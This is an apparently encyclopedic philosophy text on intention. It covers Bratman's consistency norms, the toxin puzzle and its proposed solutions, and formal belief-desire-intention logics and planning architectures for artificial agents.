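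Bratman objects to intermediate requirements, such as believing that one is more likely than not to succeed, because intentions have to combine into larger plans and beliefs of this sort don't combine. If Ann has an independent 60% chance of finishing each of two errands, she is more likely than not to finish each one, but her chance of finishing both is only 36%. Under such a requirement, she could rationally intend each errand but not the pair.

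Even the weaker rule may be too strict for long lists of intentions. Speaks raises the paradox of the preface, in which an author believes every statement in her book and also believes, sensibly, that the book contains a mistake. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet she doesn't seem irrational. Similarly, someone with thirty New Year's resolutions may intend to keep each one while being fairly sure she will break at least one. Bratman's demand for strong consistency seems to make her irrational, since she couldn't carry out all thirty intentions if her beliefs were true.

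### Can one try to do the impossible?

Speaks discusses two people who seem to intend something they believe won't happen. One goes to a demonstration to influence public opinion, although he believes that demonstrations never do. The other aims a punch at a karate partner who knows it is coming and will certainly dodge. Speaks thinks that, to the extent that the demonstrator believes his presence will change nothing, he doesn't intend to change public opinion. He may be there for another reason, such as standing with his friends. The karate student may be pretending that the fight is real, and within the pretence he doesn't believe his partner will dodge.

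These replies are plausible, but trying seems less demanding than intending. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that her arm is paralysed and asks her to try to lift it. She believes the doctor but makes the effort anyway. It would be strange to say she intends to lift her arm, but natural to say she is trying to lift it and intends to try. We might describe Maisy the same way if she heaves at the welded door in frustration.

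Frederick Adams denies even this, because he holds that trying also requires beliefs of some kind. His followers might say that the patient is only going through the motions, or that she secretly has some hope. Speaks thinks it implausible that trying is subject to a condition as strong as Bratman's. If Speaks is right, a person can rationally try to do what she can't rationally intend to do. Bratman relies on this possibility in his argument against the Simple View.

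### The two targets

Bratman's argument uses a video game in which a player guides a missile towards a target. The player is skilled, but the game is hard and he doubts he will hit it. If he does hit the target in the way he was trying to, he hits it intentionally. If he plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits target 1 but misses target 2, he still hits target 1 intentionally.

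Now suppose that the games are linked, and he knows it. There is a reward for hitting either target, but if both missiles are about to hit, the machines shut down. He decides it is still worth playing both. Suppose, for example, that each missile has a 30% chance of being on course, whatever happens to the other. If he plays one game, he has a 30% chance of the reward. If he plays both, he has a 42% chance that exactly one missile is on course, which wins the reward, and only a 9% chance that both are, which shuts down the machines.

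He plays both games and hits target 1. Bratman then argues as follows:

1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he therefore intends to hit target 1.
3. His attitude to target 2 is exactly the same, so he also intends to hit target 2.
4. He knows that he can't hit both, so it would be irrational to intend to hit each.
5. But he isn't being irrational.
6. So the Simple View is false.

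The player might instead intend to try to hit each target, or to hit one of the two. In Bratman's terms, hitting target 1 is within the *motivational potential* of this intention, which means that he can hit it intentionally in the course of carrying the intention out. The term doesn't explain why the hit is intentional. To explain that, Bratman suggests conditions such as these: the player wants to hit the target and for that reason intends to try, and he then hits it in the way he was trying to, through his own skill.

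A defender of the Simple View might say that only intentions for the future have to be consistent. Bratman replies that the player may have been planning all day to play, and that his intentions are still part of his plans when he picks up the controls. Beliefs also have to be consistent, even when they are about the present.

The player seems to do more intentionally than just hit one target or the other. He steers a separate missile at each target, corrects its course by watching that target, and stops when he sees that he has hit target 1. If he had a single gun and could aim only at the pair of targets, then hitting one or the other would be all he did intentionally.

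A more serious reply is that inconsistency is usually irrational but is justified here by the better chance of a reward. Bratman answers that the player gets that better chance by trying to hit each target, so he needn't intend to hit each. Speaks points out that this won't persuade someone who accepts the Simple View, since she will probably also think that trying to do something requires intending to do it. *Consistency Among Intentions and the 'Simple View'* rejects the Simple View but denies that Bratman's example refutes it, and questions a common principle about rational intentions that Bratman relies on.

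Speaks finds some of Bratman's other examples more convincing. A woman running a marathon knows she will wear down her running shoes. She intends to get to the start by nine, so she works out how, but she doesn't look for ways to wear down her shoes. If they don't wear down, she won't try harder. Wearing them down is a side effect that she foresees but doesn't intend. Bratman thinks she may still wear them down intentionally, especially if they are a family heirloom and she thinks about the damage as she runs. A defender of the Simple View could say that she does it knowingly but not intentionally. This seems reasonable for ordinary shoes, but less so for the heirloom.

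### A weaker rule for conflicting ends

Núñez considers what follows if the player really can rationally intend to hit each target. Some philosophers think so because they hold that trying implies intending, or that to intend something is simply to have it as a settled goal. They often conclude that rationality doesn't require consistent intentions at all. Núñez shows that they could accept a weaker norm instead. The usual norm is:

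*End consistency*: if you intend one end, and believe that achieving another would prevent it, you don't intend the other.

The proposed replacement is:

*End-intention consistency*: if you intend one end, and believe that *intending* another would prevent it, you don't intend the other.

Philosophers have already made a similar change to the norm of means-end coherence. You have to wake at six to catch the flight to Venice, but you needn't intend to, because the donkey will wake you anyway. Restricting the norm to actions wouldn't be enough, as a case from Frances Kamm shows. A doctor is going to give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve her pain, and knows that it will kill her. The doctor also intends to admit a new patient, and can free a bed only by killing an existing one. Killing a patient is a necessary means of admitting the new one, but the doctor needn't intend it, since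 she believes that she will do it anyway as a side effect of relieving the pain. The norm should therefore cover only means that one believes one has to *intend*.

The replacement norm allows the player to intend to hit both targets. He isn't a good enough shot to believe that intending to hit target 2 would make him hit it, so he doesn't believe this intention would stop him from hitting target 1. If the targets were so easy that he was sure to hit whatever he intended to, the norm would forbid him to intend both. This seems right, because by deciding to hit one he would knowingly be deciding to miss the other.

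Núñez claims only that nobody has given a case that counts against the replacement, not that the replacement is true or the usual norm false. But the replacement seems too weak to take the usual norm's place. Suppose Ann notices that the dinners clash, still intends to attend both, and has no idea which she will end up at. She doesn't believe that intending to dine with Carol would keep her from dining with Ben, because she might go to Ben's anyway. She therefore satisfies the replacement norm, though she is plainly irrational.

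Some of the disagreement is about what to call an intention. Suppose the player wins a kettle for hitting target 1 and a toaster for hitting target 2. It is sensible for him to aim at both targets, but not to give away his old kettle and his old toaster in advance. Bratman reserves "intention" for attitudes that people can build further plans on, and those have to be consistent. Intentions need not be consistent if we also count any goal that someone is pursuing.

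### A million dollars for an intention

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a case in which an agent would gain enormously by having an intention and would gain nothing by carrying it out. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a certain toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but has no lasting effects. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before the time for drinking, and you are free to change your mind once you have it. There are four possible outcomes:

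| | You drink tomorrow | You don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| You intend to drink at midnight | $1 million and a day's illness | $1 million |
| You don't intend to at midnight | a day's illness | nothing |

The best outcome is to intend at midnight to drink and then not drink in the afternoon, since having the intention leaves you better off whether or not you drink, and drinking leaves you worse off either way. But you can't get this outcome by planning for it. If you plan to change your mind in the morning, then at midnight you don't intend to drink, but at most, as Kavka puts it, intend to intend to.

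The billionaire's contract rules out outside incentives that would force you to drink, such as signing away all your assets to your least favourite political party if you don't. It also rules out hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, or forgetting the relevant facts. The ban on hypnosis would be pointless if intending to drink for no reason were conceptually impossible, so Kavka presumably doesn't think it is. Your problem also differs from Larry's, because you aren't too frightened of the toxin to drink it and would gladly be ill for a day in exchange for the money.

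According to Kavka, the puzzle shows that intentions are dispositions to act based on reasons for acting, not inner performances or commands that we can give ourselves at will. If they were commands, you would only have to watch the clock and give the command at midnight. But you have no reason to drink. He thinks you can't intend whatever you like, because your intentions depend on your reasons for action, just as your beliefs depend on your evidence. He says that you either can't form the intention or would find it extremely difficult, which leaves open how far the limit is psychological.

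Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument in steps, which come to this:

1. By tomorrow afternoon, you will either have the money or not, and drinking won't affect it.
2. So you will have no good reason to drink, and the pain will be a substantial reason not to.
3. You know this tonight.
4. You can't intend to do something if you correctly believe that you will have no good reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.
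5. So you can't intend tonight to drink the toxin tomorrow.

*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* claims only that ordinary agents cannot form this intention. It excludes masochists and people who value steadfastness for its own sake, since they would have a reason to drink the toxin.

### The case for drinking

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) accepts that you can't intend to do what you believe will be irrational, but denies that drinking the toxin would be irrational. On his view, some of your reasons in the afternoon come from the commitment you made the night before rather than from what drinking would cause.

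Gauthier starts from the courses of action you can choose as a whole. You can choose to form no intention and not drink, which leaves you as you are. You can choose to form the intention and drink, which leaves you a million dollars richer and ill for a day. You can't choose to form the intention and then not drink, although this may happen if you change your mind. The best course you can choose therefore includes drinking. Drinking passes Gauthier's test for commitments, as mowing the lawn did, because you end up better off than if you had made no commitment. So it is rational to drink, and since you can see this in advance, you can sincerely intend to drink.

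To make this less strange, Gauthier supposes that the billionaire would accept a mechanical arrangement. Just before midnight, someone ties you to a couch with a tube in your mouth, and a time lock releases the toxin in the morning. Most people would agree that it would be rational to spend such a wretched night for a million dollars. Gauthier argues that it would surely be better to decide to drink and get a night's sleep. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink".

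McClennen's resolute chooser would also drink the toxin, for the same reason that she would mow the lawn. In McClennen's version of the puzzle, which Bratman discusses, the machine also tests whether you have the capacity to act on your plan, so only someone who would stick to the plan can win. Tricking yourself into the intention by forgetting the facts at midnight would not help, because you would remember them the next day and refuse to drink.

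Bratman replies, as he would about Ann and the lawn, that by the afternoon you would obviously do better not to drink. The couch example doesn't answer this, because someone tied to a couch has no choice to make in the morning. It can be rational to arrange to swallow the toxin even if it isn't rational to choose to swallow it when nothing forces you to.

One might also argue that by forming the intention you made yourself a promise. Levy objects that the promise had no moral purpose, because you made it to get rich. Any reason it gives you to drink comes from your own interests, and by the afternoon those all favor not drinking.

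### How far Gauthier's argument goes

Gauthier's main objection to Kavka's view is that it makes rationality self-defeating. A person who always does what will have the best consequences from then on will sometimes do worse than someone who can commit herself. Levy replies that rationality may be self-defeating in this way. It may be rational to become someone who will do something irrational, even though doing it remains irrational.

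Gauthier's own theory also implies that an agent cannot form some useful intentions. Suppose two farmers share the upkeep of a lane and one thinks of stopping. The other would like to threaten to let the lane fall into ruin, though she needs it herself. If the threat failed and she carried it out, she would be worse off than if she had never made it, so by Gauthier's test carrying it out would be irrational. She knows this, so she can't sincerely make the threat, even if it would probably have worked. Gauthier allows that she might rationally adopt a general policy of making and enforcing threats, provided its overall benefits outweigh the harm she would suffer by enforcing this one. But no such policy could include an "apocalyptic" threat, one that would bring disaster on the person who carried it out.

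Gauthier had earlier argued that it can be rational to make some threats and to be disposed to ignore threats. Parfit (2001) illustrates a consequence of this view in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. You and I are on a desert island, and each of us can see what the other is disposed to do. You keep threatening to set off a bomb to make me your slave, so I make myself someone who ignores threats. This was a good disposition to acquire, but in a momentary lapse you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. On Gauthier's earlier view, it would be rational for me to refuse, even though I know that we will both die. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later changed his theory.

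The change makes the theory more believable but weakens the argument for drinking the toxin. If an agent can sometimes do worse because she is rational, even on Gauthier's view, then the same consequence isn't enough to refute Kavka's view. Gauthier can still say that this happens less often on his view, but it isn't clear why that should matter to an agent who already has the money and is deciding whether to drink the toxin.

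MacIntosh (2022) argues that Gauthier's theories don't make it rational to carry out such intentions. According to MacIntosh, the only theory that would pass Gauthier's own test is one on which the agent should first revise her aims so that carrying out the intention serves them. In the toxin case, you would have to come to want to drink the toxin, and then you could intend to drink it in the ordinary way. This would be sensible if you could do it, but few people can make themselves want a day's illness before the midnight deadline.

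### Reasons for having an intention

The million dollars is a reason to *be in the state* of intending to drink the toxin, but not a reason to drink it. Ordinarily, the two kinds of reason go together. If Ann has a good reason to catch the early train, she also has a good reason to intend to catch it. In the toxin puzzle, the agent has only a reason to be in the state, which philosophers call a *state-given* reason. Semerani (2025), in *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle*, mentions the proposal that state-given reasons aren't real reasons for intentions. On this proposal, someone who fails to form the intention hasn't failed to respond to a reason for it, because she has only a reason to *want* the intention or to do things that would bring it about.

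The same distinction applies to belief. If someone offers you a million dollars to believe that the Earth is flat, you have an excellent reason to want to believe it but no evidence that it is true. You might spend a year with people who believe it, hoping to be persuaded, but you can't come to believe it just by thinking about the money.

An indirect approach can be easier with intentions, because people can often give themselves new reasons to act. Mele (2021), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, considers signing a contract that gives your most prized possessions to your worst enemy if you don't drink the toxin. The contract would give you a reason to drink it, and perhaps you would then intend to. The billionaire forbids this, but most people who reward intentions don't. If Ann can pay Ben a deposit that he keeps unless she mows his lawn, she can sincerely intend to mow it, and he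 can see that she intends to.

All these methods work by making it likely that the agent will do what she intends. The deposit gives Ann a reason to mow, MacIntosh's agent has changed what she wants, and Gauthier's agent drinks because she thinks it rational. None of these agents gets the benefit of the intention while knowing that she will avoid the burden of the act. Gauthier and Kavka agree that nobody can sincerely intend to drink while planning not to. An agent could win the million without drinking if she accepted Gauthier's argument at midnight and Kavka's the next morning, but she can't have planned to change her mind.

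## Formal logics of belief, goal and intention

Since the late 1980s, computer scientists have tried to state theories like Bratman's in formal logic, partly to specify how artificial agents should behave. The best-known attempt is Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), which defines intention using belief, goals, action and time instead of treating it as a basic notion.

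### Intention as a persistent goal

Each world in Cohen and Levesque's logic is a single course of events, without branches. BEL p is true if p is true at every world compatible with an agent's beliefs, and GOAL p is true if p is true at every world she has chosen. Her chosen worlds must be some or all of her belief worlds, a condition called *realism*, so she can't have a goal that she believes impossible. Realism also makes "goal" a technical term. If she believes that the sun will rise tomorrow, it rises in all her chosen worlds, so the sunrise counts as one of her goals.

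Further definitions narrow these goals down to intentions. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, write them out in full. The first is for an *achievement goal*:

A-GOAL p = GOAL(LATER p) ∧ BEL ¬p

LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some time. Ann believes that her tooth is not yet filled, and in all her chosen worlds it will be. A *persistent goal* is an achievement goal that she doesn't give up too soon:

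P-GOAL p = A-GOAL p ∧ BEFORE(BEL p ∨ BEL(never p), ¬GOAL(LATER p))

BEFORE(q, r) means that if r ever comes true, q comes true first. So Ann can drop the filling as a goal only after she comes to believe either that she has had it or that she never will.

An intention to perform an action is a persistent goal of having performed it knowingly:

INTEND-TO-DO a = P-GOAL(DONE(BEL(HAPPENS a)?; a))

The question mark marks a condition that must hold at that point, and the semicolon means "followed by". Ann's persistent goal is to have done a immediately after believing that she was about to do it. The definition of an intention to bring about a result p is similar:

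INTEND p = P-GOAL(∃e DONE([BEL ∃e′ HAPPENS(e′; p?) ∧ ¬GOAL ¬HAPPENS(e; p?)]?; e; p?))

Here Ann's persistent goal is to have brought about p by some sequence of actions e. Just before she starts, she must believe that she is about to do something that will make p true, and e must bring about p in at least one of her chosen worlds.

The belief condition excludes lucky success. If Maisy intends to open the safe but unknowingly dials the combination while testing the dial for her colleague, she hasn't done what she intended, because she didn't believe she was about to open the safe.

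### The dentist and the two bombers

Ann believes that the filling will hurt. She intends to have the filling, but she doesn't intend to be in pain. A logic of intention should therefore reject this principle:

(INTEND p ∧ BEL(p → q)) → INTEND q

Logicians call the difficulty of separating what an agent intends from the side effects she expects the *side-effect problem*. It is serious for Cohen and Levesque's logic, where an agent's goals are whatever is true in all her chosen worlds, and her chosen worlds are all belief worlds. Ann has the filling in all her chosen worlds, and fillings hurt in all her belief worlds, so being in pain is one of her goals.

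Cohen and Levesque use persistence to stop the pain from also being an intention. If the dentist tells Ann about a new anaesthetic, she can drop pain as a goal at once, although she doesn't believe that she has suffered it or that she never will. The pain was therefore not a persistent goal, so she didn't intend it.

Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) compares two bombers. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children in order to frighten the enemy into surrendering. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory next to a school. He knows that the children will die, and after much worry he has decided that destroying the factory is worth it. Both expect to kill the children, but only Terror Bomber intends to. He has to work out how to kill them and must reject any other plan that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, such as moving troops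 nearby. Strategic Bomber doesn't have to do either. If he learned that the school was empty, he would be relieved and still bomb the factory, while Terror Bomber would need a new target.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that persistence blocks the inference only if the agent at some time stops believing that the side effect will follow. Suppose Ann believes throughout that fillings hurt. As long as the filling is her goal, so is the pain. Once she has had the filling, she gives up both goals, but by then she believes that she has been in pain. She never gives up the pain too soon, so it meets the definition of a persistent goal. (If she gave up the filling as impossible, she could drop the pain too without believing that she would never be in pain, and then it wouldn't count.)

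Likewise, if nobody ever tells Strategic Bomber that the school is empty, and he bombs the factory as planned, the children's deaths are one of his persistent goals. The two bombers would act differently if they learned that the school was empty, but the persistence condition concerns only what actually happens.

### Branching time and kinds of commitment

Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a third basic attitude alongside belief and desire. Logics of this kind are called BDI logics. Each world in these logics is a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. An agent who is unsure of the facts considers several trees possible. For example, if Ann doesn't know whether the dentist works on Saturdays, she considers two trees possible, each with a branch where she goes and a branch where she stays at home.

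Goals, for Rao and Georgeff, are desires that are consistent with each other and that the agent believes she can achieve. For every belief world there must be a goal world that is the same tree with some branches removed or none, and for every goal world there must be an intention world related to it in the same way. Ann thus moves from what she thinks is open to her, to what she wants, to what she has settled on. If "optional p" means that p comes about on at least one branch, two rules follow:

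INTEND(optional p) → GOAL(optional p)

GOAL(optional p) → BEL(optional p)

Rao and Georgeff leave persistence out of the definition of intention. They add it as a separate axiom, which can differ between agents. The axiom for *single-minded commitment* is:

INTEND(inevitably p) → inevitably [INTEND(inevitably p) UNTIL (BEL p ∨ ¬BEL(optional p))]

where "inevitably p" means that p comes about sooner or later on every branch. A single-minded Ann keeps her intention until she believes that her tooth is filled or no longer believes that this is an option. For *blind commitment*, we delete the part after "or", so she keeps it until she believes she has succeeded. For *open-minded commitment*, we replace "¬BEL" with "¬GOAL", so she may also drop the intention if she no longer wants the filling.

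Combined with the compatibility rules, these axioms have the surprising effect of restricting what an agent can come to believe. Ann can only intend what she believes to be an option, and if she is blindly committed, she keeps intending to have her tooth filled until she believes that it is filled. Until then, she can't come to believe that every dentist has left town, so blind commitment prevents her from accepting the bad news rather than making her carry on despite it.

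Rao and Georgeff also assume that nobody keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed Ann must therefore drop her intention at some point, and she can do so only once she believes that her tooth is filled, so she will eventually believe it. As they point out, the proof doesn't require her to do anything to get it filled. They prove a more useful theorem for a single-minded agent who performs only intended actions and keeps her beliefs about where those actions lead. She too will come to believe that she has succeeded, and if her beliefs are true, she will have succeeded.

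### Explaining why the pain is unintended

Rao and Georgeff avoid the side-effect problem because their compatibility rules apply in only one direction. Every belief world must have a corresponding goal world, but some goal worlds may correspond to no belief world. Ann's filling may be painless in one of these goal worlds. She then neither has the goal of being in pain nor intends to be, no matter how long she believes that fillings hurt.

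This blocks the inference without explaining why it is wrong. Strategic Bomber's model needs an extra world where he destroys the factory and the children survive, and Terror Bomber's must not have a world where he succeeds and they survive. But we know which worlds to include only because we already know what each of them intends. The logic still implies that people intend all the logical consequences of what they intend, so a nurse who intends to bandage an injured man would also intend that somebody be injured.

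Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, look for an explanation in the *control constraint*, that one can intend only what one believes one has control over. They build on a proposal by Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein that every intention answers a *decision problem*, which is a question about what to do. Ann intends p if and only if two conditions hold:

1. p is true at every world where she does what she intends.
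2. p is at least a partial solution to the decision problem she is facing.

For Beddor and Goldstein, a decision problem divides the worlds into options, such as going to the station by bus, by tram or on foot. Khaitovich and Özgün argue that this is too coarse. Their example is a clerk who has to find a customer's ticket for train (2;13). He knows that this is the train that leaves from platform 2 at 13:00, so the worlds where she gets a ticket for train (2;13) are the same as those where she gets a ticket for the 13:00 from platform 2. Yet he intends only to give her the ticket with the right number. Khaitovich and Özgün therefore treat decision problems as basic items and stipulate in each model which sentences help to solve which problems. Their logic is *hyperintensional*: it can treat two sentences differently even if they are true at exactly the same worlds. It replaces the unwanted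 principle with a restricted one, which says that if someone intends p, and p necessitates q, she intends q as long as q also helps to solve her decision problem.

It is less clear that control explains the cases. In one of Khaitovich and Özgün's examples, a citizen intends to pay her taxes, knowing that the monarch will spend them on ceremonies. They say she has no control over how her money is spent, but she could keep it from the ceremonies by not paying. They mention a stricter notion of control, on which the agent's own actions must be central to explaining the result. That helps with the citizen, because the monarch's decision explains the ceremonies, but not with Strategic Bomber, whose bombs explain the children's deaths just as well as they explain the loss of the factory. He also thought hard about the children when deciding what to do, so their deaths seem to bear on his decision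 problem, and the restricted principle would then imply that he intends them. We could reply that the deaths were only a drawback of one solution, not part of any solution. But this is close to saying that he didn't intend them, which is what we wanted to explain.

### How ability enters

Cohen and Levesque's realism requires only that an agent consider her goal possible, and their definition of intention adds little about what she can bring about. In an example from the lecture course *Individual and Collective Intentionality* (Herzig and Lorini, 2009), Ann always has breakfast just before sunrise. She might count as intending the sunshine, because she will have done something immediately before it appeared and the definition doesn't require her breakfast to cause the sunrise. The definition is also too strict, since it requires her to act herself, and people often carry out an intention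 by asking someone else to act.

Rao and Georgeff's "optional" is also weaker than ability. In their sense, p is optional if it comes about on some branch, even if that depends on what other people do. This resembles the existential analysis, so Susie can believe that hitting the bullseye is optional.

The KARO framework, which Bernd van Linder, Wiebe van der Hoek and John-Jules Meyer developed in the 1990s, makes ability a separate ingredient. The name stands for knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities. For an action a and a result p:

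CAN(a, p) is true if and only if the agent *knows* that she has the ability and the opportunity to do a, and that doing a would bring about p.

A tennis player miles from any court has the ability to serve but not the opportunity. Maisy has both the ability and the opportunity to dial 448-961-5237, but she doesn't know what dialing it would bring about. In KARO, an agent can intend to do a for the sake of p only if CAN(a, p) is true and she knows that p is one of her goals.

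In *Intentions and Strategies in Game-Like Scenarios*, Jamroga, van der Hoek and Wooldridge add intentions to ATL, a logic of what groups of agents can guarantee by following strategies. In each state, each agent has a set of actions it may intend, and it performs only actions from that set. What one agent can guarantee therefore depends on what the others intend.

In the main example, a rocket and its cargo are in London, and the rocket needs fuel to reach Paris. Agent 1 can load, unload or fly, agent 2 can unload or fly, and agent 3 can load or refuel. Any of them can also do nothing. The cargo goes in if more agents try to load it than to unload it. If nothing limits the agents' intentions, agents 1 and 3 can together load the cargo even if agent 2 tries to unload it. But if agent 3 intends always to do nothing, agent 2 can keep the cargo out, because the cargo doesn't move when one agent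 tries to load it and another tries to unload it. Unlike ordinary ATL, this logic can express both what agent 2 can guarantee given agent 3's intention and what it could guarantee without assuming that intention.

Jamroga and colleagues say that a group has φ as a goal if its intended strategy guarantees φ whatever the others do, and φ wasn't already inevitable. In their rocket example, lazy agent 3 intends not to supply fuel, so the rocket will stay in London forever. Keeping it there therefore counts as the agent's goal, even if the agent only wanted to rest. They acknowledge that the definition doesn't fully deal with unwelcome but inevitable consequences of a strategy.

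### Should intending require believing oneself able?

KARO's requirement is too strong for many ordinary intentions. For example, Ann can intend to visit her sister on the island even if she does not yet know how to get there.

The computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed a much weaker condition, which van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, adopt. If pre(a) is whatever has to be true for the agent to be able to do a, then:

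INTEND a → ¬BEL ¬pre(a)

Someone can intend to take the train to Paris without believing that there are tickets left, but not while believing that they have sold out. This restriction resembles Bratman's rule against intending to do what one believes one won't do.

Shoham's condition fits Ann's trip well, but it takes no account of probability. Suppose Maisy guesses the combination of a safe at random. She thinks her guess is almost certainly wrong but doesn't strictly believe that it is, so the condition lets her intend to open the safe with it. In van Zee and colleagues' system, an agent who intends an action also assumes, when planning further, that it will have its usual result, so Maisy could start planning how to use what is in the safe. Shoham's condition seems reasonable for forming an intention, but an agent seems to need something stronger before building further plans on it.

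### Repairing the definition

In 1992, Munindar Singh published three objections to Cohen and Levesque's theory. One is that under certain assumptions a persistent goal must come true even if the agent never acts on it, much as in Rao and Georgeff's theorem about blind commitment. Creel and colleagues respond by adding the assumption that agents don't put things off forever.

Singh also showed that if intending requires a persistent goal, nobody can intend to do the same thing twice in a row. A lumberjack who has just swung his axe believes that he has just swung it. To intend another swing, he would need a persistent goal of having just swung, but he can only have a persistent goal of something he believes is false. Creel and colleagues therefore make an outcome part of every intention to act. The lumberjack can then intend a second swing because he wants a deeper cut.

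The third objection concerns people with several intentions. Suppose Ann intends to bake bread and do the laundry, and she hangs up the washing while the dough rises. Unless she knew in advance exactly how the two tasks would fit together, she hasn't carried out the sequence of baking steps that the theory requires her to have believed she was about to perform. Creel and colleagues distinguish a weak intention, which is a persistent goal of having brought about the result oneself, from a strong one, which also requires a belief that one is about to do so. Ann can have many weak intentions at once. But this weakens the protection against luck, since Maisy would fulfil a weak intention to open the safe if she dialled the combination without realising it.

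Herzig and Lorini change the definition of an achievement goal. On the original definition, Ann could have the goal that her friends throw her a party and that she doesn't believe they are throwing one. She could never believe that she had achieved this goal, so she would never drop it for that reason. Herzig and Lorini therefore require that an agent whose goal is p eventually *believes* p in all her chosen worlds. This solves the problem, but it also means that a woman writing a will can't have the goal that her grandchildren inherit her house after she dies, unless she expects to believe, after her death, that they have inherited it.

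Persistence can also be too strict. If Ann was going to the dentist only to please her mother, and her mother is now satisfied, Ann can reasonably cancel. Cohen and Levesque allow for this with an extra condition under which the agent may drop the goal, but they leave the condition unspecified. Herzig and Lorini don't need this condition, because they derive persistence from an assumption that agents don't forget their choices. An achievement goal then survives every event that the agent's choices allowed for, until she believes she has achieved it. They define an intention as an achievement goal that the agent believes others, including nature, won't see to without her. This definition correctly implies that Ann doesn't intend tomorrow's sunshine if she believes nature will see to it.

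However, this definition wrongly counts Ann as intending the pain at the dentist. She doesn't yet believe that she is in pain, she will believe it at some point in all her chosen worlds, and she knows that nobody will hurt her if she stays at home. The definition no longer has a separate persistence condition to exclude the pain.

The details are hard to get right, which has put many people off. Van Zee and colleagues report that a textbook by Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown calls Cohen and Levesque's approach "the road to hell", and that later BDI logics treated intention as basic instead. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) says that agreeing on a formal definition is still an open problem.

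### Intentions in a database

Shoham suggested thinking of intentions as entries in a database. A planner decides what to do, and the database stores the planner's beliefs and intended actions and keeps them consistent. Van Zee and colleagues turn this into a logic in which each intention is an action paired with a time. The time matters because a robot that only intends to buy food *eventually* may wait until just before the shop closes and arrive too late.

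In their example, a household robot called Bobby has enough money for food or cleaning equipment but not both. It can't coherently intend to buy both, though it could buy either one. The database is *coherent* if, given Bobby's beliefs, the robot could perform all its intended actions with their preconditions met.

The logic separates *strong* beliefs, which don't depend on Bobby's plans, from *weak* beliefs, which also depend on what it intends to do. If Bobby intends to buy food, it weakly believes that it will have some, and can plan to cook. The distinction solves a puzzle that Drew McDermott published in 1982. Dudley sees that a train is about to run over Nell, who is tied to the tracks, so he plans to rescue her. Since he now expects to rescue her, he concludes that she is in no danger and drops the plan. She is then in danger again, so he makes another plan, and so on. This doesn't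 happen if Dudley bases his decision on strong beliefs, because he only weakly believes that Nell will be safe.

Coherence requires only that there be some way to carry out all the intentions, even one that nobody wants. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food now and equipment later, and can afford both only by robbing a bank in between. His intentions are then coherent, and the database may imply that he will rob the bank.

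### Revising intentions

The database also has to change when Bobby learns something or adopts a new intention. Van Zee and colleagues adapt the standard theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed in the 1980s. It requires people to accept new information while giving up as little as possible. If Bobby learns that it has no money, it has to drop its intention to buy food. It then loses the weak belief that there will be food, and with it any plan to cook. A new intention can force Bobby to drop old intentions but not beliefs, since deciding to buy both things doesn't give Bobby more money. Van Zee and colleagues also prove that their revision rules correspond to a ranking of possible situations by plausibility and a way of selecting which intentions to keep.

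Because an agent may want to return to an intention it has dropped, Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, keep blocked goals on a list in order of priority. Their example is an agent who wants, in this order, always to be rich, to get a PhD and always to be happy. She knows that getting a PhD is incompatible with being rich and with being happy. To work out her intentions, we go down the list and accept each goal compatible with what she knows and with the goals already accepted. She intends to be rich and happy, and the PhD stays on the list as an inactive goal. If she learns that she can't be rich, we go through the list again, and the PhD becomes active and happiness inactive.

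The agent works out her intentions again after every event, so she switches as soon as a higher-priority goal becomes available. Khan and Lespérance describe this as an idealised form of rationality. It leaves out the stability that Bratman thought people's plans need, and an agent can do without that stability only if going through her list of goals again takes her no time or effort.

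## Plans as a way to act with limited time

People and machines need time to decide what to do, and the world changes while they think. If a robot spends ten minutes working out the fastest route through a building, someone may have locked a door along it by the time the robot sets off. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) designed a reasoning system for agents with this problem. They thought existing approaches had mostly ignored it. Decision theorists described an agent who chooses the action with the highest expected value, but only an agent with unlimited computing power could recalculate that at every moment. Most planning programs built a complete plan for a given starting situation, and their designers assumed that nothing would change before the programs carried it out.

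Bratman's theory of planning suggested a solution, which was to let the agent's existing plans limit what it has to think about.

### How an option reaches deliberation

The system stores the agent's beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted and a library of recipes. Four processes use this information:

1. The *means-end reasoner* proposes ways to fill the gaps in adopted plans. It can run at any time, but it must run before a plan becomes means-end incoherent.
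2. The *opportunity analyser* proposes options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings. These options need not serve any existing plan.
3. The *filter* compares each proposed option with the agent's plans. Compatible options go on to deliberation. An incompatible option goes no further unless it meets one of the conditions in the *filter override*, in which case the agent also reopens the intention that the option clashes with.
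4. *Deliberation* weighs the options that it receives against each other and adds the winner to the agent's plans as a new intention.

The filter has to be much faster than deliberation, or it would save no time. A simple one might check only whether two activities overlap in time. It would sometimes let through options that clash with the agent's plans and sometimes block options that don't.

The override has to be imperfect too. As Cariani points out in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, an override that let through only the options deliberation would choose would make deliberation unnecessary. Cariani also distinguishes reconsidering a plan from revising it. Suppose you have booked a trip to New York to see a musical, and then one of your favourite artists announces a concert near Washington. The override makes you compare the two, but you may still prefer the musical. You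 have to revise the rest of your plan, for instance by cancelling the hotel, only if you choose the concert.

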